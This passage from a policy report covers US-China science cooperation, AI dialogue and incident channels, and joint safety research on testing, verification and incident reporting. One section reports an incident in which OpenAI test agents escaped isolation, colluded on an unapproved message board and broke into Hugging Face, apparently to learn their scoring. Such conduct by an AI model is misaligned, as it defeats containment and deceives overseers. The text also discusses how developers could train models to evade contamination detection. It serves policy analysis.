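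In a comment on the post, Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, asked Cohen why the United States should bother with the agreement. Cohen thought it was a good question and saw "sloppiness" on the American side, including in checking the translation.

### Could joint research on testing AI models fall within the text?

Cohen writes that the new scope avoids "sensitive technologies" but does not cite the wording. Seligsohn and Kennedy list three main changes to the text, and a ban on particular technologies is not among them. None of them quotes a clause that names AI.

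The clearest exclusion comes from the US State Department, which announced on the day of the signing that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". McKenzie put this more strongly, writing four months before the text was public that the agreement "explicitly excludes" such work.

A press statement by one government matters even though it is not part of the bilateral agreement, because the State Department and the White House review every proposal and can reject one without citing a clause.

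The argument for including AI testing rests on the word "development". An evaluation measures a model that already exists, so two agencies comparing test methods would not be developing AI. Measurement is also one of the agreement's oldest subjects. CAISI belongs to the agency that signed the 1979 metrology protocol, and the Congressional Research Service still lists standards and metrology among the fields of the sub-agreements. If flu data count as basic research, a study of why models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test might count too.

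The US government's list of critical and emerging technologies undermines part of this argument. The February 2024 version, in force when officials signed the renewal, includes techniques for assessing AI systems and technologies for improving AI safety in its AI entry. Two agencies that jointly improved testing methods would therefore be developing a critical technology. Better tests can also help developers build more capable models, since a developer can train a model on whatever a test shows it does badly.

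Chinese commentators also disagree about what the agreement means for AI. In *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, published in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Lan (2024) accepts that AI, semiconductors and quantum computing are outside the agreement. Liu, a Shanghai researcher, told China Daily that the pact is a framework for shared challenges "such as artificial intelligence" (*US, China renew long-standing science and technology agreement*, Asia News Network). *Decades-Old Research Pact Survives China-U.S. Tensions* (Xu, Zeng and Wang, 2025) reports that some observers expect the new safeguards to hinder cooperation, while others expect little effect on fields such as AI. The second group may well be right, since most joint AI research takes place between universities and companies, which the agreement did not govern even before 2024.

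The table applies each condition to two kinds of project. In the first, CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory study how to test models reliably, using models that anyone can download. In the second, they test a company's newest unreleased model.

| Condition | Source of the condition | Research on test methods | Testing an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies on both sides | The text | Met, if the Chinese laboratory counts as one | Met only if the company lends its model |
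| Natural sciences | The text | Probably met | Probably met |
| Basic research | Officials' description | Arguable | Probably not met |
| No development of critical and emerging technologies | Officials' statement | Arguable, given the 2024 list | Doubtful |
| Approval in Washington | Officials' description; Cohen also lists it | Required | Required |

A generous but reasonable reading of the text could therefore include joint research on test methods. It probably could not include joint testing of a company's unreleased model, mainly because such testing is hard to describe as basic research between governments. The policy that American officials described in 2024 rules out both, but the White House and the State Department could change it without reopening the agreement. If Cohen is right that the agreement's scope itself avoids sensitive technologies, the two governments would also need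 a written understanding that safety testing is not a sensitive technology.

### Little activity since the signing

The Trump administration has left the agreement in place, although Marco Rubio, an outspoken opponent of it in the Senate, became secretary of state in January 2025. Seligsohn had suggested that Biden's officials added safeguards partly to make the agreement acceptable to their successors, and expected its narrower terms to lead to fewer government programmes.

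There is little sign of new protocols since the renewal. The Joint Commission's last meeting with a public report was in November 2016, and neither government appears to have announced one since the renewal. CGTN's *Shifting tech landscape*, the Chinese state broadcaster's May 2026 survey of scientific ties, covered a teachers' seminar in Quanzhou, an AI-themed exchange between Yale and Renmin University students, and unofficial talks on drones and AI safety. It mentioned no Joint Commission meeting or new protocol, although Chinese state media had good reason to report either. *Sino-US sci-tech agreement extended* (Wang, 2024) reports that, days after the signing, China's foreign ministry urged Washington to carry out the agreement effectively.

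Some protocols have ended. The Energy Department's public register lists a fossil energy protocol with China's science ministry as expired (*Agreement to Extend the Protocol for Cooperation*). The register does not show when the protocol ended, so it may have lapsed long before 2024.

In April 2025, Cohen noted press reports that the State Department planned to close the office that handles bilateral science agreements. American science agreements have more than 2,000 sub-agreements, and closing the office would leave fewer people who know what the agencies have signed. Cohen proposed replacing it with a joint office of the State Department, the White House science office and the patent office. The new office would also check what each agreement had achieved.

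In May 2026, the State Department told the House Oversight Committee that each agency decides which of its agreements to report. That is hard to reconcile with the review officials described in 2024, because a department that reviewed every project would not have to rely on agencies to report them.

Money is also short, which Seligsohn and Kennedy blame on deep cuts in federal research funding and a rule that stops recipients of National Institutes of Health grants from sharing the money with foreign partners. EcoHealth Alliance had funded the Wuhan laboratory through this kind of sub-award. The rule applies to partners in every country, so it also blocks arrangements with much better records.

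### The Pentagon's list

On July 23, 2026, the Pentagon published a new list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities" that help foreign governments obtain American technology. The list, required by Section 1286 of the defence law for 2019, names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

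Earlier Pentagon blacklists concentrated on universities with military links. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the new list adds Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's best civilian universities. Shandong University is also new, according to Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions. In China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science at the Quincy Institute, called the expansion "a watershed moment in US science policy". He thinks Washington is becoming less willing to distinguish elite civilian universities from defence institutes.

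Since fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, the Pentagon has also been barred from funding fundamental research that involves an institution on the list. China Daily reports that the ban extends to shared equipment and jointly written papers. On August 17 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with listed institutions, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who work with classified information. The Pentagon did not publish the universities' names, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*.

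The ban covers only Pentagon funding, so it does not stop CAISI or the Energy Department from working with a listed institution. It probably affects universities much more broadly, because the Pentagon has warned that ties with listed institutions could harm a university's chances of future federal funding, and few large universities can take that risk. The University of Illinois told its researchers to use "extreme caution" even in informal collaborations. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong both have large AI groups, some of which study the safety of models, so American academics in the same field have a strong reason to avoid them.

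The University of Illinois also names the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's largest research organisation, among the additions. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) shows that the 2025 update had added particular institutes of the academy, several of them in quantum physics. If the new entry covers the whole academy, it includes the Institute of High Energy Physics, the Americans' partner at Daya Bay. The Energy Department would then have an active protocol with an organisation that the Pentagon treats as a security threat.

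China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese institutions, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026).

### Data laws

Chinese law is the main obstacle to using the new data annex. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules, anyone sending "important data" abroad must first pass a government security assessment. The term covers data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health, and officials have wide discretion in applying it. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation have been exempt if they contain neither important data nor personal information. The exemption helps seismologists more than medical researchers, whose data often include personal information.

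China's Personal Information Protection Law also applies abroad when the purpose is to analyse the behaviour of people in China, as HCCA's *Unraveling Current U.S. and Foreign Legislation* explains. If a Chinese laboratory wanted to share real users' conversations with a chatbot so that an American agency could study how people get round its safeguards, the laboratory would need a legal basis for sending them. The agency would have to follow Chinese law when it analysed them. Test scores without personal information would be easier to send. But a result showing that a Chinese model gives real help with a biological weapon, which is the result the American government would most want to see, could easily count as important data.

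The annex does not remove these barriers, because cooperation under the agreement remains subject to each country's laws. VOA reported that the new terms did not make clear what protection American researchers would have if they took Chinese data abroad. The Chinese partner probably runs the greater risk, since Chinese authorities can punish a scientist in China far more easily than one in the United States.

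The United States now restricts data sharing too. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has limited bulk transfers of Americans' health, genetic and location data to China, although official government work is exempt.

### When it expires

The agreement expires on August 27, 2029, five years after the renewal took effect. A new American president will have been in office for seven months by then. According to Xu and colleagues, officials signed the last renewal nearly 16 months after the original deadline. If the next talks take that long, they would have to begin by the spring of 2028, before the presidential election, to finish on time.

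## Government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The 1979 agreement has played no visible part in the two governments' talks on AI. Diplomats and security officials held the first meeting in 2024, and trade negotiators took over in 2026. The talks have produced a shared statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue that may have met only once, and a plan for a direct line on AI incidents, which has no published rules.

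### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI. The officials met once before Biden left office, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao, head of North American affairs at China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

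Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia that May to do the same. Both governments published the Lima commitment in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny it. But neither can check whether the other is keeping it, and it covers only the final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an alarm from an AI warning system would still satisfy it.

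### The Beijing summit

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed there to a new round on AI safety. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the return of American poultry to China, but does not mention AI.

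Chinese scholars gave the subject more weight. An article from Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". That may be right, but the governments had not yet published anything showing what the leaders had promised on AI beyond meeting again.

### Two versions of the September deal

On September 19 and 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, to prepare for Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two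 governments had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier, so this dialogue was the first only within the trade talks.

Bessent's main aim that weekend was an incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

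Trump seemed less interested in new measures. On September 24 he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). His claim about China was wrong, because its internet regulator already requires safety assessments.

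The governments announced the results within a day of each other. The table compares the White House wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), with the English text in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
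| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct line | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

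Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, which nobody has built yet, but Trump uses it for all AI. An official who read the American text in the researchers' sense could conclude that it covers no incident so far, so the Chinese wording is a better basis for a definition.

The Chinese text covers the AI Dialogue and the incident channel in three sentences, as the seventh of eight items. None of the eight mentions the science agreement. A separate line says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China and the United States will therefore have one channel for AI incidents and another for military crises, although an AI system in one country that attacks computers in the other might look like both.

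### Who runs the talks

In practice Bessent leads for the United States and He Lifeng for China, though neither government's September text names a lead. In Geneva, diplomats and security officials led. It helps that the two men meet regularly and that their leaders care about the trade talks. But under this arrangement, a quarrel over tariffs could delay a discussion of AI testing.

Michael Kratsios, the American with the closest formal link to the 1979 agreement, is much less enthusiastic. As director of the White House science office, he is the American co-chair of the Joint Commission. After the September summit he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He did not oppose the talks themselves, and a bilateral channel is very different from a global regulator, but his remark suggests that the White House would resist any plan for the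 AI Dialogue to set common rules.

The government's AI testers, at CAISI, are in neither office. They work for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has differed with the Treasury over chip controls. Bessent has since played down the disagreement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If the AI Dialogue gets as far as technical work, Bessent will need Lutnick's staff.

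China's foreign ministry said after the summit that it was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's commerce ministry speaks for the trade mechanism in which the September session took place, so at least two Chinese ministries can claim responsibility for AI talks.

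### Bessent's plan to compare testing methods

On November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest account so far of what the AI Dialogue might do. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems".

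This statement comes closer to joint work on AI evaluation than any other by a senior official on either side. It is modest, since officials can compare methods without handing over a model, a test or a score. It is also only one government's expectation. Neither the Chinese text of September nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit nine days after the speech mentions testing.

An exchange could still be useful, partly because the two countries test for different reasons. China's mandatory assessments check closely for political content that the state bans, while CAISI concentrates on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Officials who compared their approaches might soon find that they mean different things by a safety test, which would be useful to know before anyone drafted a protocol.

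### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting that year. Their governments have given different accounts of what the leaders said about AI.

The American account comes mostly from television interviews. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying in one version that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and in another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that chose and attacked its own target would break the agreement as he first described it, but it might satisfy the two narrower versions if a general had ordered the wider operation.

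In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua reports this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

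The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker than the Lima one, although it covers far more weapons. Both governments published the same commitment to human control in 2024, but in 2026 one of them described a commitment to human involvement, which could mean as little as a person pressing a button when a machine recommends it. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards", but he has not said what they are.

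Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Asked what that meant, he said, "we didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The guardrails are therefore still undefined. The obvious candidates are shared testing methods and human involvement in military decisions, but so far Bessent is the only source for both.

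It is also unclear whether the AI Dialogue met. In their September texts, both governments promised another exchange, and the Chinese text put it in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account does not mention a dialogue session, and neither government appears to have announced one since. The leaders' conversation might count as the promised exchange, because the September texts do not say who has to take part.

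### The Hugging Face break-in

A break-in from July 2026 can help show what the incident channel lacks. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board nobody had approved (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

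This happened two months before the governments agreed on a channel, so nobody broke a promise by staying silent. If the channel had existed in July, whether this called for a warning would have depended on which threshold officials used, and they have hinted at more than one.

| Possible threshold | Would the break-in have counted? | What officials would have needed to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to national security, as the Americans proposed before the summit | Doubtful, since the target was a private platform | Whether the agents could have reached government systems or critical services |
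| A serious incident involving one side's models, as Bessent put it in November | Probably | How far the agents got, and whether OpenAI had stopped them |
| A risk to people or computers in the other country | Possibly | Whether the agents could have changed files that Chinese users download |

The third threshold isn't in any official text, but it would matter most to Beijing. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, where people all over the world download them. Chinese officials would have wanted to know quickly whether the agents had tampered with any files.

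The warning would have had to come from the American government, because the agents belonged to an American company. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had the facts, and neither is a party to the channel. The information would have had to go from a company to a federal agency, then to whoever staffs the channel, and then to a counterpart in Beijing who could alert Chinese companies. The September texts do not name an official or agency for any of these steps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two months later that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

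There is also no deadline for warnings. Bessent has spoken only of "prompt" warnings, and that word leaves room for delay, as loose wording did when China was slow to send dangerous flu viruses to American laboratories. Existing rules for companies would not help much. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too long when agents are still breaking into computers, and a state office in California has no channel for warning Beijing. METR had published its findings by August, and China would have learned very little from a confidential warning after that.

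So the channel would not have required anyone to say anything. At most it would have given a willing American official somebody to call.

That could matter a great deal in a slightly different case. If the agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead, Chinese engineers would have seen hundreds of programs working together from American servers, and might reasonably have taken this for an American intelligence operation. A call within hours, explaining that a company had lost control of a test and was shutting it down, might have stopped Beijing from retaliating.

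Beijing would also need some reason to believe the call, because a government that really was attacking could tell the same story. The caller could give the addresses of the servers and the time the company planned to switch them off. Chinese engineers could then check the addresses against their own records and see whether the attack stopped at that time. These details would reveal something about the American company's systems, so officials would have to decide beforehand how much they could disclose, since they are unlikely to settle that with company lawyers during an attack.

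A line also works only if somebody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. Regular test calls would at least show that the line is staffed.

Some incidents would not fit the channel. Many Chinese models are free to download, so a criminal in a third country can run one without the developer's knowledge. If the criminal used it to attack an American hospital, American investigators would probably know before anyone in Beijing did. Bessent's idea that each side should report on its own models therefore suits downloadable models badly, though it suits companies that run their models on their own computers, as OpenAI does.

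### Chips and complaints

The two governments competed openly while they talked. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. It eased some limits in the months around the Beijing summit, including those on Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford.

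On November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new limits extend to data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could rent computing power from chips they were not allowed to import. Bessent said that the H200, by then Nvidia's second-best kind of AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disagreement over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit.

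American officials have also complained about Chinese models. In a memo in the spring, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In the interview in which he praised the agreement on military decisions, Bessent said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

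Bessent argues that competition and safety are separate subjects. He has a point about the military understanding, since neither side gives up a better model by promising to keep a human involved. Testing is harder to separate from competition, because an evaluation begins in the same way as distillation, a method of copying a model. Both involve sending the model a large number of questions and recording the answers, which distillation then uses to train another model. A Chinese laboratory that asked to test an unreleased American model would therefore be asking for the kind of access that American officials already suspect China of abusing.

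The chip limits could also make some joint work harder, because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power, and Chinese researchers who rent it abroad may now have less. But the Shenzhen meeting went ahead in the same week as the new restrictions, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI safety. After Geneva, where China complained about similar restrictions, the talks stopped for two years. The difference is encouraging, though the Shenzhen meeting was only a few weeks ago.

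### How observers judge the talks

Most observers agree that the governments have achieved little so far but disagree about whether the institutions they are building will matter. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A DigiChina contributor similarly called the new institutions from the Beijing summit a profound achievement that had attracted little attention.

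These hopes rest on the idea that officials who meet regularly become better at handling trouble. The science agreement's record partly supports this, since the particle physicists' committee met every year and kept producing work. For now the AI Dialogue looks more like the Joint Commission, which met irregularly. The Dialogue has had one known session, and a second is uncertain.

The former American officials in Chow's report make a more self-interested argument, that AI talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but Chinese officials can read the same argument, which gives them a reason to say less. China would also learn about American models from the talks.

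The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, is more sceptical. Its *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals in the Beijing summit and concluded that strategic competition had not changed. Heritage expects later meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. That is a fair reading, but it leaves room for an AI incident channel, which is only meant to limit a risk and could do so even if the two countries never agreed about chips or Taiwan.

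Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there.

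## Which AI safety research the two governments could share

American and Chinese specialists could take on several projects together, including comparing testing methods, as Bessent proposed. Some would require little more than exchanging documents, while others would mean showing a rival how to find an AI model's most dangerous capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) sorts the options by what could go wrong.

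### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint safety research. It could make AI more capable everywhere, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. It could help the weaker side catch up. It could expose non-AI secrets, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks. And it could let a hostile partner plant a backdoor, a hidden way into software that both sides use.

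They rated four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of the models.

| | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
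|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They concluded that verification and protocols are the easier areas, without ruling out the other two.

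These ratings are judgments, and the paper does not weigh the benefits. Protocols carry little risk mainly because they contain what both sides already know, so the two governments might also learn little from them. None of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, and Chinese specialists might rate the areas differently. In 1996, a Chinese weapons institute refused the mine-blast project, which was verification research, as too revealing.

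Later work has cited the paper but does not seem to have tested its ratings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on it but is more hopeful about evaluations, listing some as areas where rivals could gain from working together. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information. The comparison suits incident reports better than evaluations, since an evaluation might help someone build a weapon and a report on a failed engine would not.

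American and Chinese scientists already work together without an agreement on AI. In AI research as a whole, they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' main foreign partner and still was in 2022, the last year with complete data. But the great majority of American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, so those written with Chinese researchers are a small share of the total.

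European institutes may not be able to bring the two sides together. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that Britain and Germany, two of the larger producers of AI research, are closely tied to American research but not to Chinese research.

### Testing methods

The two governments could exchange their rules for how many times testers repeat a question, how much computing power a model may use, and how to tell whether it saw the answers during training. Much of this is already public. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026. NIST, its parent agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on another draft, about measuring how much a model helps a person do a task. Like the reactor regulators' public documents, these guides cost nothing to share, and a Chinese laboratory can already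 download them.

The two sides would gain more by finding out why their results disagree. In the spring of 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model anyone can download. DeepSeek's results put it about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek and CAISI had chosen different tests. Here are five of CAISI's, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

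| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 78% | 44% | 34 |

The pattern suggests that the Chinese model had seen some of the public questions, or very similar ones, in training. But the first two tests are also too easy for both models to show a large gap. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. American and Chinese researchers could find out by working together to write new questions as hard as the old public ones and checking whether the scores fell.

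CAISI turned the results into a single scale with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a question that V4 Pro answers correctly half the time, GPT-5.5 would be right about 93% of the time.

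CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. The Daya Bay physicists froze their analysis for the same reason. A Chinese laboratory could accept this rule without trusting CAISI if both sides registered their choice of tests in advance.

The main thing that could leak is the method testers use to detect that a model has already seen the test questions, because a developer who knows the method can train a model to evade it.

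### Tests for dangerous skills

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Published papers describe the main steps, so the useful questions are about what goes wrong, such as why a culture died and what to change. Specialists often know the answers from experience and have never written them down. Once they write them down for a test, the answer key is a troubleshooting manual. The questions also reveal which steps a government's experts think would stop an attacker.

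The techniques for running such a test are also sensitive. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to get better answers out of it. In one early example, telling the model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some developers have since built this instruction into their products. A rival that learned CAISI's current techniques could build them into its own products too.

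A test of an AI model's hacking ability can also be used to train models to hack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. A developer with a copy of the simulation could train a model on it until the model finished every time.

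Some hacking tests can be public. The same assessment used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Both countries could run it and compare results. But for new flaws and for biology, the most they could safely exchange is probably a list of the dangers they test for and a warning when a model passes an agreed level.

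Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would avoid military secrets, but politically it may be the worst place to start. In its 2025 tests, CAISI marked DeepSeek's models down for repeating misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, while China's own assessments check that models do not produce political content the state bans. Testing whether a model completes a long task safely, or lies to its user about what it did, would be easier for both governments to accept.

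Secure enclaves might solve part of the problem. These are sealed areas inside a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer would load the model, the testers would load their questions, and only the agreed score would come out. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that has built early versions of such a system. But both sides would have to trust the chip, and American companies design most of the best ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its AI chips, which Nvidia denied.

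### Verification tools

Some verification tools are simple. A developer can publish a fingerprint of a model, a short string of characters calculated from its files. If anyone changes the files, the fingerprint changes too, so a customer can check that a downloaded model is the one the testers examined. Researchers in both countries could agree on how to calculate it without giving anything away.

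Models available only over the internet are harder to check, because outsiders see the answers but not the files. Mathematical proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, but they need a lot of extra computing. Researchers are also designing chips that record how much computing a training run used. Developing such a chip together might require the two sides to show each other how their hardware works. Inspections also carry a security risk, since an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees its locks and cameras. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder to keep a backdoor hidden.

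A third possibility is marking AI-generated text, pictures and video. China has required labels on this material since September 2025, and companies in both countries use hidden watermarks. The specialists could agree on a common format for the labels. They would have to be more careful about sharing watermark detectors, because a forger can use one to check whether a watermark has been removed.

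### Incident reports

American officials are still working out their terms for AI incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses "information sharing" for a continuing exchange of safety knowledge in all directions, and "incident reporting" for a formal notice to a designated authority. A joint project with China could begin with either. Information sharing would cover general lessons from past failures. Incident reporting would need a form that officials on both sides could read quickly.

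The two governments could share a blank form for reporting AI incidents without revealing sensitive information. It might have fields for when the incident began, whether it is ongoing, what the AI system did, which computers it reached, and whom to call. Officials would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues put this work under protocols, the area with the lowest risk, which seems right.

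Sharing a completed form is riskier. A company that explains how its agents escaped a test may reveal a flaw that it has not yet fixed, and the other government could use it. The form could cover only what the other side needs to protect itself, leaving the cause for a later report. The two sides could practise on invented incidents, or on old ones that investigators have already described publicly.

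### The institutions that would do the work

The natural American partner is CAISI, which NIST now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most of its published tests carry the old name. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, fits the technical work well, since it includes working with other agencies on evaluation methods and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

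Other parts of the mandate would worry a Chinese partner. CAISI must assess "adversary" systems, look for backdoors in them, and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence). The same people would be sharing findings with Chinese testers and judging Chinese products for American buyers. This is a particular problem for protocols, because each government wants to write them, even though they carry the lowest technical risk in the ratings.

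China's candidates divide the work among them.

- **The China AI Safety and Development Association** speaks for its members abroad. They include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It could arrange meetings and find the right experts, but the testing would fall to its members.
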